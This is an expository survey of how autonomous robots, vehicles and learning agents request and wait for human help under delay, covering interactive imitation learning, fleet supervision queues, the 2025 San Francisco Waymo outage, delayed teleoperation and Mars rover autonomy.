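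Other robots learn whether a call is worth making. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring an area chooses at each step between continuing and alerting its operator. It cannot directly observe the operator's skill or whether help would speed up its work, so it judges from its recent progress and the results of earlier interactions. The model also allows for an operator who does not respond, which is more realistic than assuming that every call is answered. However, a robot that stops calling because nobody answers still needs a safe way to continue.

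### Until someone answers

The methods make different assumptions about the time between a call and an answer:

| Method | When the human must answer | What the robot does until then | Measurement of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Before the next retraining | Follows its own policy | None |
| SafeDAgger | In the same step | Not defined | None, but one run predicted disagreement a second ahead |
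| EnsembleDAgger | In every step | Not defined | None |
| LazyDAgger | After a pause of any length | Pauses the task | Switching time, as a cost to the human |
| ThriftyDAgger | After a pause of any length | Stands idle in the user study | Idle time of simulated robots |
| ConformalDAgger | In the same step | Not defined | None, only missing answers |
| PAINT | At any time | Can act at random | None |
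| Reward-DAgger | When the trigger fires | Not defined | Time until the call, not until the answer |

The best evidence on slow humans comes from human-gated learning. Zhu and colleagues model a supervisor who adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. A distracted supervisor has a higher tolerance. Suppose the robot's error is 0.1 in every step and the window covers about 30 steps. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 takes over after six steps, and one with a tolerance of 2 after 21. One with a tolerance of 4 never does, because the window never contains that much error. (The example is original.)

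Zhu and colleagues found that robots learn less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. If the supervisor takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. It then repeats the original mistake, and the supervisor has to step in again.

One remedy uses the supervisor's rough report of how late each takeover was. A stretch of driving that exceeded a high tolerance for error must have contained more error than one that stayed within a lower tolerance. The robot learns from many such comparisons which actions led to the takeovers, and in simulation it crashed less often. This makes late corrections more useful as training data, but it cannot undo crashes that happened before the supervisor reacted.

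None of these results shows how a robot-gated method performs when a supervisor answers late and the robot cannot pause. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering ThriftyDAgger's target call rate at night, when fewer operators are available. This would reduce the number of calls by raising the thresholds, so the robot would act alone in stranger and riskier states just when help is hardest to get. A safer design would leave the thresholds unchanged and treat the night like any planned outage, with only familiar work for the robot. (This is an original argument.)

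## One supervisor for many machines

A mentor who needs only a minute per answer can still respond late if other machines' requests came first. The delay depends on how many machines share the mentor, how often they request help, and the order in which the mentor answers them.

### How a queue makes answers late

Suppose each machine asks two questions an hour and the supervisor takes a minute per answer on average. Twenty machines then ask 40 questions an hour, and the supervisor can answer 60. Queueing theory gives an average wait, including the time it takes to answer, of

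1/(60 − 40) hours = 3 minutes.

With 28 machines, the supervisor has room for only four more questions an hour, and the average wait rises to 15 minutes. A fleet 40% larger waits five times as long. (The calculations in this subsection are original.)

At one action per second, a three-minute delay lasts 180 rounds. In the earlier example of late training answers, a delay of 90 rounds was enough to make the bound on added risk vacuous.

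The formula assumes that one supervisor takes questions in order and loses no time switching between machines. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. If every answer took exactly a minute, the averages would fall to 2 and 8 minutes. Finally, it assumes that machines send questions independently of each other and keep sending them while they wait. That may be true of a machine that keeps working under a fallback policy, but a machine that stops while it waits sends no new questions. The table compares the two cases.

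| Machines | Average wait if they keep asking | Average wait if they stop | Machines stopped on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 28 | 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 |
| 40 | Grows without limit | 11 minutes | 10 |
| 60 | Grows without limit | 30 minutes | 30 |

When machines stop to wait for the supervisor, the queue can't grow longer than the fleet, but 60 machines with one supervisor do no more work than 30 would without interruption.

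The least realistic assumption is that machines ask questions independently, because machines that run the same policy find the same things unfamiliar. Suppose one event makes every machine ask an extra question at once, while their usual questions continue. With 20 machines, the supervisor clears the backlog in about an hour. With 28, it takes about seven hours, because the usual questions leave time for only four extra answers an hour. Sharing supervisors helps with ordinary fluctuations. Two people who share 56 machines answer in about 8 minutes on average instead of 15. Sharing helps much less when an event affects all 56.

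### Fan-out and neglect time

Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can control, which Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, trace to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right again. One person can serve at most

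neglect time / interaction time + 1

robots. With 30 minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction time, that is 31.

This maximum requires the robots to need help in turn, never two at once. If 31 robots need help at random times and stop until they get it, they wait five minutes on average. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. If an emergency cut it from 30 minutes to two, the maximum fan-out would fall from 31 to three. (These are original calculations.)

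### Learning whom to help first

A person who watches many robots may not notice which one needs help most. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, let people manage four simulated robots and recorded which one they chose to control at each moment. From these choices, a neural network learned to score each robot's state. The model assumes that a person chooses robot i with probability

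e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all robots),

so three robots with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get the person's attention 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. When the same person manages twelve robots, the system computes all twelve scores and switches the person to the robot with the highest.

A simpler method would assume that every robot the person did not choose needed no help. That is wrong whenever the person was busy with a more urgent case, which is normal in a queue. In tests with simulated users, choosing robots by Swamy and colleagues' scores was right 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method.

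Twelve participants then managed twelve robots each, and they did significantly better when the system chose a robot for them. Only highlighting the chosen robot had confused people in a pilot study, so the final version switched users to it automatically. The scores rank the robots but don't show whether the ones left waiting are safe. The scoring also assumes that the robots are independent of one another.

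### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque and colleagues study several supervisors who share a fleet and train it at the same time. All the robots run one policy, which learns from every correction. In each step, Fleet-DAgger assigns people to robots as follows:

1. It gives every robot a priority score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
2. A person who has just started helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which was five steps in the simulations.
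3. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has high priority.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the robot with the highest priority among those without help.

Different scores give different versions of the algorithm. Hoque and colleagues propose C.U.R., which puts robots that have failed and need a reset first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk of failing. At the start of training, it ignores failed robots so people can teach the policy instead of resetting robots that will soon fail again.

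They measure success by the return on human effort:

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In three simulated tasks with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran the learned policies for 10,000 more steps with help only for resets. The table shows the totals for two of the tasks: a humanoid that has to walk without falling, and a robot hand that has to turn a cube without dropping it.

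| Who got help in training | Humanoid: successes | Humanoid: falls | Hand: successes | Hand: drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 11,925 | 70 | 523 |
| Random robots | 746 | 340 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Uncertain robots first | 618 | 570 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| ThriftyDAgger's priorities | – | – | 4,296 | 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 289 | 6,033 | 2,344 |

Random help produced a better policy for the hand than C.U.R. did, and in both tasks it led to more successes than helping uncertain robots first. C.U.R. had the most successes during training, so the allocation that gets the most work done during training may not produce the best policy.

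In a test with four physical robot arms and two people, C.U.R. did only slightly better than the other methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest this was because people often choose freely between equally good actions, which makes the robot uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

These experiments say little about late answers. In the humanoid test above, robots trained with C.U.R. were idle for five steps per fall, which is exactly how long a reset takes, so they never had to wait for a free person. When Hoque and colleagues left one supervisor with all 100 robots, the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. The model also assumes that people know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. (The calculation of idle time is original, as is the next paragraph.)

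The priorities would also have to change where failures are irreparable. C.U.R. prioritizes failed robots over those about to fail, which makes sense if a reset repairs everything. If it can't, the supervisor should help the endangered robot first. The return on human effort has the same weakness, because a failure lowers it only through lost reward and the time a reset takes.

### When questions compete for reviewers

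All these methods decide which machine gets help next. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on robot fleets, still describes deciding when and how operators should intervene as a central bottleneck. Sending operators fewer questions is one way to relieve it.

In research on learning to defer, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. In the standard formulation, which *AI, Meet Human* (2024) sets out, each case costs either the machine's error or the human's. Passing on one case doesn't delay any other. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, add the queue. Their example is a social network, where reviewers are scarce: Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each. In every period, the platform makes three decisions:

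1. When a post arrives, the platform sees its type but not whether it is harmful. It immediately keeps or removes the post.
2. It decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. It picks one waiting post for the reviewers. If they finish it in that period, they learn how harmful it is and reverse the first decision if it was wrong.

A wrong decision does harm in every period until someone reverses it or the post's lifetime of ℓ periods ends. Let r be the expected harm per period from the better automatic decision. The expected harm is then rℓ for a post that nobody reviews and at most rd for one that waits d periods for review. By Little's law, the total waiting time of all posts equals the sum of the queue lengths over all periods, so waiting causes expected harm of at most r per period for each post in the queue.

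In the theory of delayed feedback, delays are imposed on the learner from outside, but here the algorithm causes them by choosing what to send for review.

### A rule that takes the queue into account

The algorithm of Lykouris and Weng, BACID, sends a post for review only if

rℓ / √(Kℓₘₐₓ) ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. The left side grows with the harm that a review could prevent, and the right side estimates how much the post would delay others. The reviewers then turn to the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and take its oldest post.

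Suppose there is one type, one post arrives per period, and the reviewers finish half a post per period. Posts live for 10,000 periods, and each is equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, so r is 0.5. The table compares three rules with an ideal in which half the posts get an instant review. (The figures are original calculations from the paper's formulas.)

| Rule | What happens | Extra loss per period |
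|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | Every automatic error stands | 2,500 |
| Review everything | The queue grows until posts expire before their review | At least 833 in a long run |
| BACID | About 50 posts wait, for about 100 periods each | At most 126 |

In general, BACID's average regret per period is of order w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + K, measured against a policy that gets instant reviews but cannot use more reviewer time than is available within each window of w periods. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which every policy from a broad class has regret of at least √ℓₘₐₓ/6, so no policy in that class can improve on BACID's square-root dependence on the lifetime. In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly fell from nine to two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while the regret of rules that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to the lifetime.

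### Keeping room for training queries

BACID has to know how harmful each type is on average. Lykouris and Weng show that learning this optimistically, by assuming that reviewing an unknown type is as useful as the evidence allows, can fail in a congested system. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the algorithm doesn't know the rate for videos. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so reviewing a text post prevents more harm. The queue of text posts is always longer, the reviewers never reach a video, and the platform keeps every video because it has no evidence against them.

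The remedy is a second queue with room for a single post. If the algorithm can't determine whether a type is harmful on average, it puts a post of that type in this queue, and the reviewers take it first. This adds terms to the regret bound that vanish in long runs, mainly one of order Kℓₘₐₓ/√T. Another version groups types that take about equally long to review, so the bound no longer grows with the number of types.

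The same problem could arise in a fleet. If supervisors always answer the most urgent safety queries first, a busy fleet may never get answers to its training queries, and its need for safety queries will not fall. (This is an original observation.)

The model assumes that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows how long each post will last, and that harm accumulates at a constant rate. A post that nobody reviews also needs a tolerable automatic decision, just as a machine needs a safe fallback when no supervisor is available.

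Little's law also gives a fleet's risk from waiting. Suppose that a stopped machine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each minute. With 20 machines in the earlier example, 1.4 are stopped on average, which gives 0.7 expected catastrophes a year. With 28 machines, it is 1.7. (These are original calculations.)

### The San Francisco power failure

A surge of questions can stall a real fleet, as the San Francisco power failure of December 20, 2025 showed. According to the SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop and ask for remote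 assistance when they are unsure. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

The cars stopped while they waited for an operator, which was much less safe for the fleet than for a single car. The stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent, as Swamy and colleagues' scoring does, can't work out that order.

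More staff might not have solved the whole problem, because the power failure also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection can't get an answer even when staff are free.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The company then began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current fleet size. By the time of a city hearing in March 2026, it had also introduced a form of triage for operational problems, according to the SFCTA.

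The software change replaces many similar questions with one answer for the whole fleet. This is the best remedy for correlated requests, provided the answer is right everywhere. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if none of these crossings had led to an accident, the risk per crossing could be as high as one in 2,300, at 95% confidence, and humans had confirmed some of them. (This assessment is original.)

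### What officials have learned about staffing

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent (Waymo, 2026). If each request takes a minute to answer, the agents can keep up only while vehicles average fewer than 1.4 requests an hour. At that rate, if all 70 agents handled only a batch of 1,500 simultaneous requests, the last vehicle would wait about 21 minutes, and it might need help again at the next dark traffic signal. (These are original calculations.) Most agents can only give advice. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

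At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many operators it had per vehicle, or when it would add capacity. City officials complained that the company had been slow to respond to them too, taking almost an hour in one case.

US senator Edward Markey opened an investigation in February into remote assistance at seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. In a letter to Waymo, Senator Markey's office (2026) noted that companies had published little about how often operators have to step in, and that many had not disclosed how many vehicles each operator covers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the investigation found large differences in response times and operators' qualifications. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office doubts this because of a federal investigation into an incident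 with a Waymo car.

Markey planned a bill with rules on operators' location and qualifications, on the latency of the connection, and on reporting. Latency was probably a minor part of the delay in San Francisco. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* gives Waymo's median one-way latency as about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad, while a queue can add minutes. A limit on latency alone would leave that queue untouched. To see whether a company has enough staff, regulators would need to know how long vehicles wait for an answer when many of them ask at once. (This is an original argument.)

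## Remote control over long delays

Adding supervisors can shorten a queue but not the travel time of a radio signal. Engineers faced this limit in the 1960s, when they began to plan machines on the Moon that people would operate from Earth. The operator would see the effect of each command about 2.6 seconds after sending it, because the signal has to travel to the Moon and back.

### Move and wait

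Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between a hand control and a simple remote arm that copied its movements. In related tests, people had to grasp a small block with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Without instruction, most of Ferrell's operators came up with a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next one. This kept their work accurate but slow.

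The number of waits depended on the precision of the task. It grew with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the error allowed at the end, so each halving of the allowed error added about the same number of waits. Ferrell could therefore predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements without one. A rough version of the rule is

time with delay = time without delay + waits × (delay + reaction time).

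Suppose a task takes 6 seconds without delay and needs 14 waits, and the operator takes 0.2 seconds to react after each one. The table also shows the time for an arm that can do more by itself and needs only two waits. (These are original calculations.)

| Round-trip delay | Time with 14 waits | Time with 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds (Moon) | 45 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 3.5 seconds | 58 seconds | 13 seconds |
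| 188 seconds (Mars at its closest) | 44 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 25 minutes (Mars at its average distance) | 5.8 hours | 50 minutes |

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) repeated the test with a more capable arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. They watched on a television screen, and a loop of videotape delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. All three adopted a move-and-wait strategy, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without delay. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than the delay. The delay most affected the final, most precise part of each task.

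The operators also had trouble waiting, because their hands drifted as they tried to hold the control still, and even breathing could spoil a careful alignment. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm during each wait. Without one, the operators had no action that kept the state unchanged while they waited.

Even a short delay can make operators alternate between moving and waiting. In one simulated task, they switched to this move-and-wait strategy once the delay reached a quarter of a second. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, an older study related to remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in early trials, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a set pace.

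### Why delayed forces can make a robot unstable

Operators often work better if the control pushes back when the robot touches something. With a delay, this force can make the system unstable. If the robot presses against a wall, the force reaches the operator's hand late and pushes it back. This movement reaches the robot later still and pulls it off the wall. The operator feels the resistance vanish and presses again. Each correction responds to a situation that has already passed, so the swings can grow. The operator can't avoid this by waiting for better information, because the force itself moves the hand.

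A simple model shows how delay limits the speed of correction. Let x be the position error, and suppose the system corrects it at a rate g, using a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = −g · x(t − τ).

The error dies out only if the correction rate g multiplied by the delay τ is less than π/2. Penin and Matsumoto's *Teleoperation With Time Delay* gives 7 seconds as the usual round trip for controlling robots in Earth orbit. At that delay, g must stay below 0.22 per second, whereas a delay of 0.1 seconds allows a rate 70 times higher. (These two figures are original calculations.) *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes the same kind of limit as a constraint on bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the system can follow.

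### Passivity and wave variables

Engineers can prevent this instability by limiting energy. A component is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored or taken in, as with a spring or a brake. A system of passive components is passive too, so it can't supply the energy for a growing oscillation. But a channel that passes on velocities and forces after a delay can add energy to the system.

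In 1989, Anderson and Spong borrowed a solution from electrical transmission lines, which also carry signals with a delay. Niemeyer and Slotine restated it in 1991 in terms of wave variables. Let v be the velocity at one end of the channel, F the force there, and b a positive constant that the designers choose. The two ends exchange these combinations instead of v and F:

u = (bv + F)/√(2b), w = (bv − F)/√(2b).

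The operator's side sends u to the robot, and the robot's side sends w back. The power flowing towards the robot is

Fv = ½u² − ½w².

Each wave therefore carries its own energy. A constant delay holds that energy in transit but doesn't change the amount. The energy that has entered the channel minus the energy that has left it equals the energy of the waves still on their way, which can't be negative. This makes the channel passive, however long the delay. If the operator, the robot and the objects it touches are also passive, so is the whole system.

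The operator pays for this with a poorer sense of touch. For slow movements and a one-way delay of τ, the channel makes a freely moving robot feel heavier by a mass of bτ, and makes a rigid wall feel like a spring of stiffness b/τ. If b is 10 newton-seconds per metre and τ is half a second, the added mass is 5 kg, and pressing on the wall with a force of 2 newtons moves the hand 10 cm. A smaller b makes the robot feel lighter but the wall softer. (The example is original.)

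The guarantee also requires a constant delay. If the delay grows during a movement, the wave arrives stretched out in time and delivers more energy than the sender put in. A broken connection has a similar effect if the receiver keeps repeating the last value. If the receiver substitutes zero instead, the formula for u gives F = −bv, a force that opposes the robot's motion, so the robot slows down. (These observations follow directly from the formulas.)

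Force feedback can work over a real link with a round-trip delay of about 7 seconds. On November 22, 1999, Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues used it to operate an arm on a Japanese satellite (*Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, 2004). The system stayed stable while operators traced a slope and put a peg in a hole.

Stability is a narrower goal than safety. A passive robot can still push a glass off a table if the operator's command was wrong when sent, or had become wrong by the time it arrived.

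### Displays that predict

A predictive display shows the operator where the machine should be now, instead of where it was when the latest image was sent. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, studied such a display for driving a vehicle with a 2.6-second delay. They tested 30 people at speeds of 2 to 5 miles per hour. At the top speed, the vehicle travels 5.8 metres before the operator sees the effect of a command.

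The display runs the operator's recent commands through a model of the vehicle, much as the method of Walsh and colleagues predicts an agent's current state. It is only as good as that model. If the wheels slip and the vehicle covers 10% less ground than the model assumes, the display is wrong by about 0.6 metres at top speed. New pictures keep this error from growing any further, but they can't reveal a hazard early. If a rock rolls into the vehicle's path, the operator still learns about it late, and the display shows a clear road until then. (These are original observations.)

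An operator with a good predictive display is also tempted to abandon move-and-wait, in which they check the real result of each movement before making the next. They may then make several movements before the first real result arrives, which is safe only if the display's model covers whatever could go wrong.

### Sending goals instead of movements

In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan drew a different conclusion from the earlier experiments. They argued that because the lost time depends on the number of waits, the machine should do more between them. In their arrangement, which they called supervisory control, the operator sends a goal and a computer at the remote site uses the machine's own sensors to reach it. A second computer beside the operator can simulate the machine to provide the kind of prediction just described. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places supervisory control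 at the opposite end of a spectrum from direct control, in which the user controls the robot's motion without automated help.

One of the MIT group's programming languages was built around a single kind of instruction: move in a given direction until a sensor detects contact or the hand has travelled a set distance. The instruction includes a goal and a limit, and the remote computer can follow both without waiting for a signal from Earth. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) describes options ranging from a local controller that takes over on contact to much higher levels of automation.

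The MIT group also considered actions that the machine can't undo. Whitney represented a task as a graph, with a point for every arrangement of the arm and the objects, and a link for every possible change. An arm may be able to push a block somewhere but not pull it back, so some links run in only one direction. Each link has a penalty. If pushing is risky, the designers can give it a high penalty, and the computer will choose to lift the block and carry it instead.

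Supervisory control thus moves the safety decision to an earlier time. Under direct control, the operator judges each movement on late information. Under supervisory control, people choose the goals, limits and costs before the machine starts, and the machine applies them on current information. The danger is then a hazard that the rules fail to cover. Suppose a vehicle meets one serious hazard every 100 metres and its rules miss one in 1,000. Its chance of missing none over 45 kilometres is 64%. Delay doesn't appear in this calculation, so a faster radio link wouldn't improve the result, but better rules would. (This is an original calculation.)

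Hill and Bliss found that supervisory control helped both with and without a 3-second delay. A computer beside the robot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can, even over a perfect link.

Delegation saves less if the supervisor doesn't trust the machine. In a simulation that Ferrell and Sheridan describe, operators could use automatic routines for parts of a block-moving task. At first, the routines didn't reduce the total number of commands. When a routine contained errors, operators often called up the display to check that the system was still working. If the machine were on Mars, each check would take at least three minutes.

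### Driving on Mars

Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a question and its answer take about 25 minutes to travel. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026) reports that human drivers have planned rover routes for 28 years by studying images of the terrain and choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, then sends the plan to the rover, which carries it out.

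Engineers plan the Perseverance rover's activities each day, but once it starts driving, "it's on its own", according to a NASA statement quoted in Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. Its navigation system, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead, detects hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) away and steers around them. NASA says faster cameras and a computer dedicated to processing images let the rover do this without stopping.

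On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, its longest drive in one day by the time of JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that average speed, it reaches a hazard at the edge of its view in about 10 minutes, long before an answer could arrive from Earth at the average distance. If it stopped for an answer every 15 metres, the same drive would involve 27 stops and more than 11 hours of waiting. With one exchange of messages per day, it would take almost a month. (These are original calculations.)

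NASA (2026) announced that Perseverance set the record for distance driven on another world on October 11, 2026. It had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than 90% of them with its autonomous navigation system, AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity drove about 5% of their distance autonomously. Curiosity's share was 6.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

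Driving with AutoNav is not the same as driving without human review, because people usually check the rover's position and plan its route between drives. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives the longest drive without human review at the time as 699.9 metres. The record for a single day was then 347.7 metres, so that drive must have taken at least three days. It amounts to about 1.5% of the distance the rover has now covered. (The last two points are original calculations.)

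The rover's record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It has driven about 41 kilometres autonomously without being lost, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one fatal error every 14 kilometres (an original calculation). Engineers therefore have to rely on tests and safety margins as well as the record. Even then, sensors can miss a hazard. In 2009, the Spirit rover broke through a crust into soft sand and never got out.

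### Safe mode and solar conjunction

A spacecraft that detects a fault it can't handle usually enters safe mode, in which it suspends its planned activities, keeps its essential systems running and waits for instructions. Engineers design this waiting action in advance, but it still needs power. The Mars rover Opportunity depended on solar panels, and it never resumed contact after a dust storm blocked the sunlight in 2018.

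Mars missions also have a planned outage about every 26 months, when the Sun comes almost directly between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. In 2015, commanding paused from June 7 to June 21, according to JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun* (2015). In January 2026, communications resumed after a pause of about three weeks, according to Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026).

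Before contact paused for the 2021 Mars solar conjunction, NASA sent its spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out until contact resumed. JPL's *What’s Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter* (2019) explains that Curiosity would stop driving during the 2019 pause but continue its scientific work. Perseverance parked in the same way for the two-week pause described in JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023). Even a three-week pause is less than 3% of the time between conjunctions, so parking loses little driving time.

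During solar conjunction, engineers stop sending commands even though some might get through, because a spacecraft could act on one that the Sun had corrupted. Most theory about asking for help assumes that an answer is either correct or missing. But a corrupted answer could do more harm than none, so the safest policy during conjunction is to ignore the supervisor altogether.

### What a learning agent can borrow

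A learning agent can copy much of this arrangement. It can ask for approval of a whole task, with limits and stopping conditions, instead of asking about each action, and it can treat a doubtful message as no message. A passivity rule can also surround a learned controller, because a monitor can measure the energy that the controller puts out and add braking if there is too much, without knowing how the controller chose its actions. (The application to learning agents in this subsection is original, except where it names a source.)

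Other parts depend on a machine whose behaviour stays fixed between tests. Engineers need about 3,000 representative tests without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that hazard detection misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000. If the agent then learns from a late answer and changes its policy, those tests apply only to the old policy. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting answers, updating the agent rarely and testing each new version before it acts. The agent then learns more slowly, because waiting for the next update adds to the delay of every training answer.

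JPL's first drives planned by generative AI show another way to combine learned behaviour with a delayed supervisor. In December 2025, the laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to choose waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, AutoNav is limited to the view from the rover's own position and can't plan far ahead. The Claude models used images taken from orbit. Engineers then tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

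The learned part of the system worked on Earth, where a slow check only caused delay, while the rover's own software handled hazards on Mars. The same division would suit an agent that can separate planning from acting, but it doesn't help if the agent has to learn the hazard rules during the run, since a wrong rule takes effect before anyone can review it.

The surroundings matter as much as the software. Unlike a car in traffic, a Mars rover can usually follow a plan based on yesterday's images, because the rocks around it rarely move, and it can usually stop without obstructing anything.
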